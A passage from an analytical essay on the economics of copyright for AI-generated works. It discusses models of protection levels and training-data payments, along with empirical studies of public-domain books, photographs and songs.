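where k measures how efficiently the company trains. With k = 5, a value they often use, and free training, the example above gives these results. At φ = 1 nobody works by hand, so Q is zero and quality stays at 0.50. At φ = 0.5 it rises to 0.86, and at φ = 0.2 to 0.92. Protecting AI output fully in the first period leaves the company with nothing to learn from.

Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, expects human and AI creators to coexist, a related conclusion based on an analogy with share prices. Economists have long argued that if share prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to research companies, and prices would then stop reflecting it. Li argues that, similarly, if AI supplied everything people wanted at almost no cost, nobody would spend money making anything new, and AI models would become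 outdated. The argument works best for news, because someone has to find out how a council voted before a chatbot can summarise it.

Paying for training data can bring human work back. Suppose the company has to pay f = 0.2 for each good work, and twice as many creators are active in the second period. At φ = 1 our illustrator would now earn 0.42 by hand, so she gives up AI, as do the rest of the most skilled 23%. The company buys all their good work, quality reaches 0.82, and a fee of about 0.02 per use covers the payments.

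At φ = 0.2, the same payment keeps quality at 0.50, compared with 0.92 when training is free, because too few people want AI tools for the company to recover the cost of a worthwhile improvement. Payment helps when protection is strong but hurts when it is weak, and Yang and Zhang's own charts show the same pattern. In *To copyright or not to copyright*, London Business School's account of the research, Yang advises countries that give AI content more copyright to also do more to pay people for their original work.

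If the payment is set above a certain level, the company buys no data, and creators earn nothing from training, just as they would if the data were free. In the calculated cases, a moderate payment is best for AI quality, consumers and the total gain over both periods.

### The regulator's choice

Yang and Zhang compare three regulators, who care about consumers, about everyone's combined gain, and about the quality of AI models. The one who cares only about consumers always picks the lowest φ of the three, though that needn't mean no protection at all, as the peak at 0.28 shows. The other two usually pick a much higher one. (With abundant data and free training, AI quality reaches its maximum whatever φ is, so the third regulator has nothing to choose.)

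The exception is when training is free and data is scarce. A regulator who wants better AI but can't make developers pay for training should then set φ as low as possible, so that people keep working by hand. Yang and Zhang apply this to the United States, where leading scholars argue that most training is fair use. They write that in that case it "might not make sense" to give AI output much copyright. They also find that being unable to charge for training considerably harms both AI quality and the total gain, so a low φ is only the best option available when developers can't be charged.

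On this reasoning, the American refusal to protect AI output could be good for AI development, which is the opposite of what Thaler told the Supreme Court. But American law hasn't settled whether AI companies can train on copyrighted work for free. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes two rulings from 2025 that are hard to reconcile. One court held that the AI developer Anthropic could train on books it had bought but not on books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Another ruled for Meta on very similar facts, but stressed that the writers who sued might have won with better evidence.

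In Yang and Zhang's charts, the best φ depends mainly on whose gains the regulator counts and hardly changes as AI improves, the market grows or training becomes more efficient. The best payment for training data varies much more, rising as the market grows and falling when developers learn to do more with less data. These patterns come from a few calculated cases with similar starting values, so they are less certain than the results Yang and Zhang prove.

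### If the assumptions are wrong

Yang and Zhang assume that people can tell AI work from human work. They point to Chinese labelling rules and a Californian disclosure law, and suggest heavy penalties for lying. But people don't always disclose their use of AI, as in Jason Allen's application. Suppose that at φ = 0.2 every AI user claims to have worked by hand, half of them get away with it and nobody punishes the rest. AI users can then expect 60% of full earnings instead of 20%, and the share of creators who work by hand drops from 48% to 21%. If everyone gets away with it, everyone uses AI, exactly as at φ = 1. The regulator's choice of φ then has no effect, and paying for human training data doesn't work either, because companies end up paying for disguised AI output.

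Yang and Zhang also assume that only human work improves AI models. This seems the weakest of their assumptions, and their most interesting conclusions depend on it. They say their main results still hold if AI output helps a little, as long as human work helps more. But they acknowledge that developers also learn from how people use and rate their systems, and Yang has said that future text models will depend partly on synthetic data that people have carefully selected. If more use produces better training data, strong protection could improve AI models by attracting users, and the case for a low φ under free training would no longer hold. The results for abundant data would mostly hold, because they don't depend on anyone making new work.

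In the model, consumers can get AI content only from creators who sell it, but real readers can also ask a chatbot directly. Dai and colleagues cite studies showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell after ChatGPT appeared, and a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted readers from publishers. As with the $2 story in the previous section, sellers can charge less when buyers can generate something similar themselves, so a higher φ helps sellers less and costs consumers less. The model's conclusion that stronger protection raises creators' income and demand for AI tools would hold only where buyers still want someone else to do the prompting.

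The last of these assumptions is that AI companies compete hard. At φ = 1 in the example, a single company free to set its own first-period fee would earn the most by charging 0.13. Creators' income would fall by about half, from 0.25 to about 0.13, and most of the difference would go to the company, which would then hold much of what copyright gave creators.

In the February 2024 version of the paper, Yang and Zhang find that stronger protection can slow the improvement of AI models when one company has a monopoly. Once protection has led nearly everyone to use AI, a better model brings in few extra customers, so the company has less reason to pay for one. But that version fixes the fee in advance. A real monopolist could charge more for a better model, which would restore some of the incentive. It is therefore safer to conclude that protection may not speed up AI development in a concentrated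 market than that it would slow it down.

### Two other models from 2026

In Yang and Zhang's model, the regulator sets the price of training data. Dai and colleagues instead model a law that only lets creators refuse to have their work used for training, while a powerful AI company sets the price. They find that creators put in too little effort, and that the shortfall is usually largest for the most original creators.

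Suppose each unit of effort, h, by an original creator adds 1 to the value of the AI model, and the effort costs her ch²/2. The ideal effort for society is h = 1/c, where one more unit costs as much as it adds. To get effort h, the company has to pay ch per unit, or ch² in total. It therefore maximises h − ch², which gives h = 1/(2c), half the ideal. Creators whose work is much like everyone else's come closer to their ideal effort, reaching about 79% of it when there are very many of them. Their ideal is already low because their work is mostly redundant, and the company gains little by pushing their pay down further.

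Dai and colleagues call this the "originality penalty". They propose that an organisation should bargain for creators as a group, as ASCAP and BMI do for songwriters, and pay more to those who add the most. They assume in their calculations that the organisation would know how much each person adds, which would be difficult to determine in practice. They also conclude that free training would end all human effort, but only because the creators in their model have no other customers. In Yang and Zhang's model, creators can still sell to the public, so some keep working when training is free.

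Dai and colleagues also describe a "curse of precision". As AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. That work is then less useful for training the next AI model, so the price of training data falls and original creators may leave. Here Dai and colleagues assume that the company considers only immediate profit and pays everyone the same price. They acknowledge that if the company could recognise original work and pay more for it, those creators would have no reason to leave. They don't consider who owns AI output, but their argument still matters for φ because, if it is right, work people make themselves can lose its training value when they lean on AI for ideas.

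*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* is about a different ownership question, which is when the author of an existing work should have a claim over an AI system's output. It proposes that an output should infringe a work if the system could not have produced the output without that work in its training data. Under present law, the test is whether the output and the work are substantially similar.

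Suppose four stories sit at equal distances along a line, and a system can write anything between the stories it has read. Without the first story, it couldn't write anything in the first third of the line, so everything there would infringe that story. Likewise, everything in the last third would infringe the last story. Only the middle third is free of claims. With eleven evenly spaced stories, the free part grows to 80% of the line.

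The paper proves that the free part eventually covers almost everything if very unusual works are rare enough. In fields where breakthroughs keep coming, such as literary fiction, some outputs may always depend on a single book. The most original authors, who suffer most from the buyer's power in Dai and colleagues' model, would have the strongest claims under this rule. The paper doesn't model prices or incomes, so it can't show whether those claims would be worth much. Even so, they would limit what people could do with unprotected AI output, because a story that nobody owns could infringe the novel it depends on. In a crowded genre, that risk would shrink as more books came out.

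## Are works without copyright cheaper and easier to find?

Yang and Zhang chose the numbers in their market model, but publishers have sold real works without copyright for centuries. Old novels are the best-documented case, because accidents of law left some free for anyone to reprint while very similar ones stayed under copyright. Comparing the two groups tests the prediction that copies of an unowned work sell for little more than the cost of copying.

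### When anyone can sell the same book

Suppose it costs $8 to print a paperback and get it to a reader, and its only publisher charges $12. Once the copyright expires, competition from other publishers can bring the price close to $8. The price of an e-book can fall to zero.

Obscure books may come back on sale when their copyright ends. Suppose only 40 people want a reprint of a forgotten novel, and each sale leaves the publisher $4 after printing, or $160 in total. Tracing the author's heirs and agreeing terms with them might cost $1,000, so nobody reprints the novel while it is under copyright. Once it is in the public domain, a company that prints copies to order might spend only $50 on a scan and a cover, and can make a small profit.

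But if four companies have the same idea, each takes in $40 and loses money. None of them will pay for an advertisement that sends buyers to the other three. So we can't tell from theory alone whether unowned works are easier to find.

### What readers pay

Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, studied an 1814 British law that lengthened copyright. Parliament was clarifying a rule that publishers had to deposit books with research libraries when a member who was also an author got it to add the extension. Before then, copyright lasted 14 years if the author died within that time and 28 years if not. The new law gave the dead authors' books 28 years too. It also extended living authors' copyright to the rest of their lives, but this added little because the average author was already 46 when a book first came out.

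The three economists compared how prices in the two groups changed after 1814, a method called difference-in-differences. Rising literacy or cheaper paper should have affected both groups, so neither can explain a gap between them. Doubling the length of copyright was associated with a price increase of roughly 50%. Publishers used to sell an expensive edition to eager buyers first and cheaper ones later, and a longer copyright let them wait longer before releasing the cheaper ones.

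All these books had an owner at first, so the result shows the effect of extra years of ownership, which may differ from the effect of never having an owner. Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, also points out that the customers then were mainly commercial lending libraries.

Modern researchers have instead used a change in American law. In 1998, Congress added 20 years to existing copyrights, just after novels published in 1922 had entered the public domain. Novels from 1923 stayed under copyright until the end of 2018 if their owners had renewed it. No author could have foreseen this, so which old novels were still under copyright between 1998 and 2018 was nearly random.

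Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, compared novels from either side of that line. Her sample was the ten bestselling fiction titles of each year from 1910 to 1936. According to the American Economic Association's *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019), the protected titles had 26 fewer editions in 2013 than similar unprotected ones. Protected editions also cost 27% more. (The association's article calls the unprotected ones 27% cheaper, but a 27% premium works out as a 21% discount.)

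The price result is fragile. Liebowitz (2023), in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?*, found that 22% of the editions in Reimers's sample were used books, whose prices the copyright owner doesn't control. When he excluded them and controlled for page count, the premium fell to about 7%, too small to distinguish from chance.

The premium appears larger in his own data. He used BookScan, a service that collects sales data from most American book retailers, and looked only at editions that sold at least one copy in 2004. Protected editions cost about 20% more than unprotected ones of similar length and format. For the best-selling quarter of editions, which accounted for 98.9% of copies sold, he puts the premium at about 50%. That figure looks low, because his regression uses the logarithm of the price, and the coefficient he reports translates into a 66% premium.

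Paul Heald, a law professor, found a similar split in *Property Rights and the Efficient Exploitation of Copyrighted Works* (2008). According to Liebowitz's summary, Heald compared the cheapest editions of 287 old novels still in print and found no price premium for those under copyright. Among 40 novels that people still read widely, the copyrighted ones cost between 41% and 81% more. Penguin Classics paperbacks, which share a publisher and a format, cost 56% more per page when the novel was under copyright.

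The premium is concentrated in popular books, probably because an owner can charge extra only if readers want that particular novel and won't accept another. Few people insist on a forgotten romance from 1925, so its owner has to price it like any other paperback. Liebowitz's 2009 article for the Cato Institute illustrates this. He found no effect on price when he counted every title equally, but a different result when he changed the weights.

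All the American comparisons are weakened by comparing one group of novels with a different group. In *What Happens When Books Enter the Public Domain?*, Flynn, Giblin and Petitjean (2019) avoided this problem by comparing the same titles across Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Copyright terms differ between these countries, so a book can be free to copy in one and protected in another. Among e-books that public libraries could license, they found much higher prices where a book was still protected. The price difference was typically far more than the author or heirs would receive.

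Library licences are an unusual market, and these countries differ in size as well as in law. But comparing the same book across countries rules out better quality as the reason protected novels cost more. The size of the price gap also fits the theory, because e-books have no printing costs to keep their prices up.

### The missing books of the twentieth century

Heald (2014), in *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, instead sampled what was on sale. His research assistant wrote a program that generated random ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions of books, and looked each one up on Amazon. Only about 1% matched a new book, so the search took several weeks. To find out when each book first appeared, the program looked for its oldest edition in the Library of Congress, according to an earlier draft, *How Copyright Makes Books and Music Disappear* (2013).

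The final sample had 2,266 titles. Editions of books from before 1923 made up 72% of the total, and more books from the 1880s were on sale than from the 1980s. In the draft, Heald counted more than three times as many from the 1850s as from the 1950s, even though publishers brought out far fewer books in the 1850s.

These counts exaggerate the number of different old books on sale. *The Hole in Our Collective Memory*, on downes.ca, quotes a passage explaining that a random number is far more likely to match an edition of *Paradise Lost*, which had 401, than a novel with only one. Heald found that public-domain titles had on average four times as many editions as protected ones. Dividing the old books' 72% by four and recalculating the shares leaves them with roughly 39% of titles. By the same rough adjustment, the 1850s would have slightly fewer titles on sale than the 1950s, rather than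 three times as many. That is still surprisingly many for books that old.

The Illusion of More's *Don't Blame Disposability on Copyright* questions whether copyright makes the newer books disappear. Most books stop selling soon after they come out, and publishers have no reason to keep printing books that nobody buys. But if age were the only cause, books from the 1850s should be harder to find than the newer ones, since readers have had an extra century to lose interest in them. The difficulty of tracing owners and agreeing on terms with them better explains why so many newer books stay out of print.

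Reimers similarly estimates that cutting the copyright term by one year would benefit readers by a couple of million dollars a year. According to the American Economic Association, most of the benefit would come from orphan works, books so forgotten that nobody knows who holds the rights.

Audiobooks give another test, because somebody has to pay for a new recording whether or not the novel has an owner. In *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter the Public Domain?*, Buccafusco and Heald (2012) compared 171 bestsellers from 1913 to 1922, all in the public domain, with 174 from the following ten years. The legal blog Written Description (2012) gives their counts:

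| | Public domain | Under copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Bestsellers with an audiobook | 33% | 16% |
| Recordings per recorded bestseller | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Still widely read novels with an audiobook | 100% | 80% |
| Recordings per recorded novel in that group | 6.25 | 3.25 |

The widely read groups had only 20 novels each, so 80% means that four protected novels had no recording. Part of the public-domain lead comes from LibriVox, a project whose volunteers read old books aloud. About 10% of the public-domain novels were available only as free LibriVox recordings. Without those, the gap narrows to about 23% of public-domain novels against 16% of protected ones. Professional recordings cost about the same in both groups, perhaps because the narrator and the studio cost the same whether or not a novel is protected.

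Some books remain unavailable even without copyright. Flynn and colleagues also looked for e-books by authors they considered culturally valuable, and for 59% of those authors they found none in any of the four countries, whether or not the works were under copyright. Publishers have little reason to publish a book that hardly anyone wants, even when they can do so freely.

There is less evidence about music, and it is more mixed. Heald cites a survey of old American recordings that Tim Brooks did for the Library of Congress. Brooks found that owners had issued on CD an average of 14% of the popular recordings from 1890 to 1964, while other people had issued 22%. The survey shows that owners can leave recordings unissued too, but it doesn't compare recordings with and without copyright.

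Heald found that old hit songs on iTunes and YouTube were much easier to get than old books, even though many of the songs were still under copyright. He suggests that court rulings explain the difference. American courts have treated an old music licence as covering new formats, but an old book contract as leaving the e-book rights with the author, so a publisher may have to strike a new deal before it can sell an e-book. YouTube also made it cheap to deal with owners. Many people upload old songs without permission, and an owner who finds one will often leave it up and take a share of the advertising money. So copyright keeps works off the market mainly where it is expensive to find and pay the owner.

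### Does an unowned work go to waste?

Owners of old works have long argued that works without copyright are no cheaper or easier to find. The film industry's lobbyist, Jack Valenti, told a congressional committee considering a longer copyright term that "a public domain work is an orphan," according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. He thought the work would die with nobody responsible for it. In 1995, the US commissioner of patents and trademarks assured Congress there was "ample evidence" that public-domain works were neither cheaper nor more widely available, but Flynn and colleagues found that he cited none in his testimony.

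They quote the law professor Mark Lemley's reply that nobody thinks one company must own all paper clips for shops to stock them. Companies will make anything that sells for more than it costs to make. The comparison works for printing but less well for marketing, because somebody has to tell readers that a novel exists and is worth their time, while everyone already knows what a paper clip is for.

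The neglect argument is that free copies will be shoddy and that nobody will promote an unowned work. In an experiment with human subjects, Buccafusco and Heald concluded that audiobooks of public-domain and protected novels were of equal quality, which contradicts the first claim. Liebowitz has the strongest evidence for the second.

He took the top ten novels of every year from 1895 to 1950 and checked how many copies each sold in 2004. The 110 protected titles sold an average of 8,799 copies, and the 108 unprotected titles an average of 2,320. The median was 178 copies for protected titles and between seven and eight for unprotected ones. If copyright only raised prices, the protected novels should have sold fewer copies.

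He also shows that a catalogue can give a false picture of what is available. The standard American directory of books in print listed 76% of the unprotected bestsellers and 55% of the protected ones. But only 41% of the unprotected ones sold a copy that year, against 48% of the protected ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some publishers list thousands of old books and print a copy only when somebody orders it. Of the 774 listed editions in his sample, 480 sold nothing in 2004, and 311 sold nothing in 13 years.

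This weakens Reimers's count of editions, since more than half of the editions she counted came from two such companies, and about 70% of those never sold a copy. Heald's Amazon sample probably has the same problem. An edition that has never sold is still available, but 40 unsold versions of one novel add very little to a reader's choice.

Liebowitz attributes the higher sales to marketing. A publisher that owns a novel can promote it to bookshops and for school reading lists, knowing that no rival will take the sales. But he has no data on what publishers spent on marketing, and he admits that his evidence is indirect.

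Another possible explanation is that the protected novels were newer. Liebowitz looked for a link between age and sales within each group and mostly found none. But the fairest comparison is between novels published just before and just after the copyright cutoff. Unprotected novels from 1917 to 1922 sold more copies on average than protected novels from 1923 to 1928. A few big sellers drive these averages, and the protected novels come out ahead on a measure that gives big sellers less weight. The fourfold gap depends heavily on a handful of protected hits from later years.

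BookScan also leaves out free downloads. Liebowitz argues that these can't explain much of the protected titles' lead, because few people read novels on a screen in 2004 and the lead didn't grow after e-readers arrived. It was 3.8 to 1 in 2004 and 3.2 to 1 in 2016. This is a good answer to the claim that free copies took sales from printed ones. But people who downloaded free novels after 2007 still got to read them, and the sales figures don't count those readers.

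Reimers concluded that copyright on old novels costs readers more than it earns its owners. She estimated sales from changes in Amazon's rankings, a method that misses many sales when a book sells dozens of copies a day. Liebowitz reran her model with BookScan's sales figures instead. The table shows the average gain per title over a year.

| | Readers' gain | Publishers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
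| Reimers's sales estimates, under copyright | $2,550 | $5,460 | $8,010 |
| Reimers's sales estimates, public domain | $12,532 | $0 | $12,532 |
| BookScan sales, under copyright | $6,287 | $22,377 | $28,664 |
| BookScan sales, public domain | $18,461 | $0 | $18,461 |

The correction reverses the total, and *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing: Comment*, a reply to Reimers's article, finds the same. Readers still gain about three times as much from a novel without copyright, and the whole reversal comes from publishers' profits. If publishers spend heavily on marketing to get those sales, some of the $22,377 is probably a cost and not a gain. Liebowitz is reluctant to rely much on somebody else's model.

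The two economists' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Reimers also found that for blockbusters such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*, owners gain more from a long copyright than readers would from free copying. A few novels like that account for most of the sales in Liebowitz's data. So copyright may well be worthwhile for the rare work whose sales repay years of promotion, while most other old novels lose little or nothing when anyone can print them.

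### A forecast for AI output

On this evidence, copies of an unprotected AI picture or story should sell for almost nothing once it is public. Their price should fall further than that of old paperbacks, which still has to cover paper and delivery. For routine material, copyright wouldn't have supported a much higher price anyway. A stock picture of a handshake is more like the forgotten romance than like *All Quiet on the Western Front*, because buyers will accept a substitute.

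Many sellers will probably offer the same item, and most will sell nothing. This happened with old books before generative AI. In 2009, BiblioBazaar produced 272,930 titles, almost as many as all traditional American publishers combined, according to a *Publishers Weekly* report that Liebowitz quotes. For each title, it produced a cover file, a file of the pages and a catalogue entry. An AI system can produce all three for a new book as easily as for an old one, so the number of AI works on sale will be a poor guide to how many people read or hear them.

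The forecast is less certain for works that never had an audience. Reimers, Liebowitz, and Buccafusco and Heald all studied former bestsellers, and few books last that long. Of 10,027 books published in 1930, fewer than 2% were still in print in 2001, according to figures that Li and colleagues cite. An AI story lacks the known title and decades of reviews that an old novel has when it enters the public domain, so it needs promotion more and is less likely to get it.

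Sellers of old novels can still make money from what comes with the text. Major publishers produced 23% of the public-domain editions that sold in 2004, although rivals could print the same words. Their customers may have been paying for a clean text, a good introduction or a name they trusted. Similarly, a company that generates songs has little reason to advertise one song that a rival can copy the same day, but it can advertise the app or playlist where people hear it.

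## Are works without copyright reused more, and who profits?

People also use existing works to make new ones. A chemist may need a handbook for her research, and a film director may want a 1920s song for a party scene. If the work is under copyright, it may cost more, and anyone who wants to copy it has to find the owner and ask permission. We would therefore expect people to reuse works without copyright more than works under copyright. The evidence supports this for science books and photographs, but not for songs in films.

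### German science books in wartime America

In 1942, the United States government began seizing copyrights owned by its wartime enemies. Under the Book Republication Program, it let American publishers bid for licences to reprint German science books. Licences lasted six months with no extensions, so a publisher that charged too much risked losing customers to a rival.

*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) studied 334 of these books, all on chemistry or mathematics. Their prices fell by 25% on average. A set of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry went from $2,000 to $400, and the American publisher sold more than 600 sets.

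Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because it affected some works and not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. The books were also current works that scientists needed, only five years old on average, whereas Reimers and Liebowitz studied old bestsellers.

Biasi and Moser measured reuse by counting citations. Before 1942, publications in English cited the average book in the programme 0.26 times a year, and publications in other languages cited it 0.30 times. Afterwards the English figure more than doubled, to 0.57, while the other rose only to 0.39. Scientists who wrote in English were the most likely to get the cheap reprints.

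American science also grew quickly after the war, which could explain part of that gap. The two economists therefore looked at similar Swiss books, which American publishers couldn't reprint because Switzerland was neutral. English-language citations to the Swiss books also rose relative to citations in other languages, but by less. Subtracting that relative rise leaves about 0.2 extra citations a year for each reprinted book (one every five years), an increase of 67%.

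The gain depended on price. Each 10% price cut was associated with about 45% more English-language citations, and the estimates imply no clear gain for books whose price stayed the same. By 1956, both rich and poor libraries had the reprints, whereas the Swiss books were mostly at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most among scientists working within 25 miles of a library with a reprint. Mathematicians benefited more than chemists, probably because chemists need expensive laboratories as well as books.

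The publishers chose which books to reprint, so the estimate is too high if they picked titles that scientists were about to want anyway. Biasi and Moser matched the reprints to Swiss books with similar prewar citation records, but they had only 39 suitable Swiss books for 214 reprints.

The programme also didn't abolish copyright. Publishers paid royalties to the US government for the benefit of the original owners. The result therefore shows what happens when competition makes a work cheaper, but not whether people reuse a work more when they no longer need permission to copy it.

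### Baseball players with and without pictures

The magazine *Baseball Digest* provides a test of that second effect. American law used to require owners to renew a copyright after 28 years. The magazine's publisher did not, so every issue from before 1964 entered the public domain. Copyrights on later issues were renewed automatically and remained in force. In December 2008, Google Books put all the issues online with the publisher's consent. Anyone could then read any issue at no charge, but could freely copy only the older ones.

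In *Does Copyright Affect Reuse*, Nagaraj (2017) counted how often Wikipedia's volunteer editors cited the magazine or used its pictures. The table shows the average number of citations in 2012 to one year's issues.

| | Issues before 1964, no copyright | Issues from 1964 on, under copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Text | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Total | 21.0 | 10.3 |

Almost the whole difference comes from pictures. Copyright doesn't cover facts, so an editor who reads in a 1970 issue that a player hit 30 home runs can report that in her own words, but she can't paraphrase his photograph.

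The number of new citations by Wikipedia's editors dropped suddenly at the legal cutoff, from 51 for the 1963 issues to 17 for the 1964 issues. If editors had cited older issues more because they found them more interesting, the number should have declined gradually from one year's issues to the next.

Nagaraj's main figure, that copyright reduced citations "by up to 135%", can't be a literal reduction, because citations can't fall by more than 100%. The free issues gained about 5.6 more citations than the others, which is 135% of the average number. That average includes the years before Google scanned the magazine, when hardly anyone cited it. A more cautious version of his calculation gives about 32%. By 2012, editors were citing the free issues about twice as often as the others.

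The difference seems to have affected readership. Among 541 players good enough for a Hall of Fame nomination, the pages of those who started their careers before 1964 gained about 20 more views a month than those of later players, or roughly 20%. Nagaraj has little data on page views from before the scanning, so he can't rule out that interest in the older players was already growing faster. The less famous players benefited most, perhaps because editors could already find pictures of the stars elsewhere.

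Losing copyright had done very little by itself to increase reuse on Wikipedia. The 1963 issues had been free to copy since 1991, and the earlier ones for longer, yet Wikipedia hardly cited them until Google put them online. By 2012, the average number of citations to a year's issues, across both groups, had risen from about 0.1 to 15.4. Wikipedia was growing too, but Nagaraj found that baseball pages gained many more citations to the magazine than comparable basketball pages did.

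Even then, most of the extra reuse came only around 2011, when some of Wikipedia's most active editors found out about the free issues. One of them told Nagaraj about seeing a free picture of the player Brooks Robinson and realising there would be others.

Copyright owners could in principle have allowed the same reuse by selling licences. Nagaraj asked the magazine's publisher about this several times and got no reply.

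### Putting a price on free photographs

The same pattern appears on Wikipedia's pages about authors. Heald, Erickson and Kretschmer (2015), in *The Valuation of Unprotected Works*, looked up 362 writers who had bestsellers between 1895 and 1969. More than 90% of the oldest writers had a picture on their page, compared with about half of those born after 1910, even though photographs of recent writers should be easier to find, since cameras became cheaper and old prints get lost. Copyright has expired on most pictures of the older writers.

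Heald and colleagues then estimated what free pictures were worth to the whole of Wikipedia in 2014. They checked 300 random pages and found that half had a picture, and that 87% of those pages relied on free ones. The picture agencies Corbis and Getty Images typically charged $105 and $117 to use a photograph online for a year. This gives the value of the fees that Wikipedia's editors avoided:

4.56 million pages × 50% × 87% = 1.98 million pages

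1.98 million pages × $105 to $117 = $208 million to $232 million a year

They added the value of the extra visitors that pictures attract. To estimate this number, they paired writers whose pages were equally popular in 2009, when neither had a picture. One in each pair got a picture later. They did the same for songwriters. Depending on the method, visits to pages that gained a picture grew by between 6 and 22 percentage points more. They dropped the lowest result as unreliable and averaged the other three, which gave 19%. At half a cent of potential advertising revenue per view, the extra visits were worth about $36 million. Their final total is $246 million to $270 million a year. (It uses $38 million for the visits, without explaining the change.)

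The $208 million total is almost certainly too high. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had an annual budget of $45.9 million, so it could never have paid that much for pictures, and most pages would have gone without one. If an editor would have paid $3 for a photograph, getting it free is worth $3 to her, whatever Getty charges. Heald and colleagues acknowledge that an asking price isn't the same as what people would pay, but they still consider it a reasonable proxy.

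The traffic estimate also contains a smaller mistake. If a picture raises visits from 100 to 119, it accounts for 19 of the 119 visits, or 16%, not 19%. Correcting this reduces the $36 million to about $30 million. Editors may also add pictures to pages that are already becoming popular, which would make the pictures look more effective than they are.

Many of the pictures that Heald and colleagues count as public domain do have owners, who let everyone use them under a Creative Commons licence, a standard form of advance permission. About three-quarters of the pictures in Wikimedia's library are free under such licences. Their figure therefore mostly measures the value of being able to use a picture without asking or paying, which owners can choose to allow.

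Written Description's *Valuing Wikimedia Commons Images* (2018) criticised the study for its small sample and for the unclear value of a page view. In a later, larger study, Erickson and two co-authors (2018) traced where else people used a random sample of Wikimedia's pictures and found 54,758 uses. They valued all such uses over the project's lifetime at $28.9 billion. Their study shows much more clearly how widely people reuse free pictures, but the dollar figure comes from the same method and has the same problem with asking prices.

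### Songs in films

Unlike Wikipedia's editors, filmmakers in one study were just as likely to use songs in the public domain as songs under copyright. Heald (2008), in *Testing the Over- and Under-Exploitation Hypothesis*, looked at how often popular songs from 1913 to 1932 appeared in films released between 1968 and 2007. The study covered 1,294 songs, according to *Heald (2008)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, an online catalogue of copyright research. A follow-up study of 601 songs also found no significant effect, according to the catalogue's entry *Heald, Shi, Stoiber and Zheng (2012a)*.

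The title refers to the fear that unowned works will be neglected and the opposite fear that they will be used until the public is sick of them. Equal use supports neither fear, but it also doesn't support the prediction that people reuse a work more when it is free to use.

The most likely explanation is that film producers can afford to pay and know whom to ask. If a film costs $20 million and the right song costs $20,000, the director has little reason to choose a different song just because it is free. Music publishers earn money from these deals, so they have good reason to respond to requests. A volunteer who wants a photograph for an encyclopedia page has no budget, and the owner may ignore her or be impossible to trace. A free song may also save the producer little, because somebody still has to record it.

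### Selling what nobody owns

The photographer Carol Highsmith began donating her copyrights to the Library of Congress in 1988 so that anyone could use her pictures for free. ABA Journal's *Photographer sues Getty Images, alleging it is wrongly selling licenses* reports that she later received a letter demanding $120, on behalf of the picture agency Alamy, for the use of one of them. Highsmith then discovered that Getty, another agency, and its affiliates were offering more than 18,000 of her photographs, according to TorrentFreak's *$1bn Getty Images Public Domain Photograph Dispute is Over*. She sued Getty for $1 billion in July 2016.

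Getty replied that it may legally sell public-domain pictures, just as publishers may sell Shakespeare, Digital Trends reported. A federal judge dismissed Highsmith's copyright claims that October. Three state-law claims survived, but she dropped them in a settlement, according to DIYPhotography's *US District Court dismisses Carol Highsmith’s $1 billion copyright claim against Getty*. Techdirt's *Getty Images Sued Yet Again For Trying To License Public Domain Images* (2019) explains that she had no standing to sue over the copyright because she had given it up.

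The Shakespeare comparison is a good defence of selling copies, but it doesn't justify the $120 letter. A bookshop may charge for its copy of *Hamlet*, but it has no right to bill someone who got the play from a library. But when nobody owns a work, no copyright owner can sue to stop a company from sending such bills. Some people will pay them because paying $120 costs less than hiring a lawyer.

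The agencies also sell licences for pictures that customers could get for free. Corbis or Getty was licensing practically identical versions of 25 of the 240 author pictures in Heald and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, at their usual rates of more than $100 a year. Some customers probably don't know that a free copy exists, but others may have good reasons to pay. If a magazine's picture editor costs $60 an hour and would need two hours to find a suitable free photograph and check its copyright status, a $117 licence is slightly cheaper.

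The hardest part of reusing an old work can be checking whether it is still under copyright. Heald and colleagues give the example of a photograph of President Roosevelt in a 1935 newspaper, which is free to use unless someone registered the copyright and renewed it in 1963. The Copyright Office's website couldn't limit a search to photographs, and the renewal records weren't online. Even a visit to the office in Washington might not have answered the question, because the office didn't keep a copy of every registered photograph. A cautious magazine may prefer to pay an agency that has already checked, and that it can blame if the picture turns out to be under copyright.

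Agency prices for Highsmith's pictures complicate the prediction that copies of an unowned work sell for little more than the cost of copying. The prediction holds for the files themselves, which the Library of Congress gives away. But an agency can offer the same file for over $100 when it comes with a good search engine and a licence that satisfies the customer's lawyers. These are asking prices, so they don't show how many people paid them or how much of the fee was profit.

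Most of the gains from free works never become anyone's revenue. Wikipedia carries no advertising, and its readers benefit from the pictures without paying. Heald and colleagues cite a survey by Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel of students who downloaded music illegally. For the students, this had much the same effect as if the songs had no copyright. Each student's gain was worth about $70, but record companies' accounts would show only the drop in spending, about $25 a year per student.

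### Who would gain from unowned AI output?

People will probably reuse AI-generated pictures more if nobody owns them. The difference should be small for factual text, because anyone may already restate what an article says. Users with no budget will gain most, such as a teacher who needs a drawing of a Roman drain for a worksheet. A film studio that wants a particular AI-generated song may use it just as often even if it has to pay.

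A picture has to be easy to find before anyone can reuse it, as *Baseball Digest* shows. Any money from unprotected AI output is therefore likely to go to the companies that run the search engines, picture libraries and playlists where people look for it.

Legal assurance may also be worth more for AI pictures than for old photographs. A photograph published in 1910 is in the American public domain because of its date, but a stranger usually can't tell whether an AI picture is free to copy. An agency that kept records of how each picture was made could charge for that information, even if anyone could legally copy the pictures. Like Highsmith, the person who typed the prompt would have no claim under copyright law to a share of the fee.

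## Do people make less new work when protection is weak?

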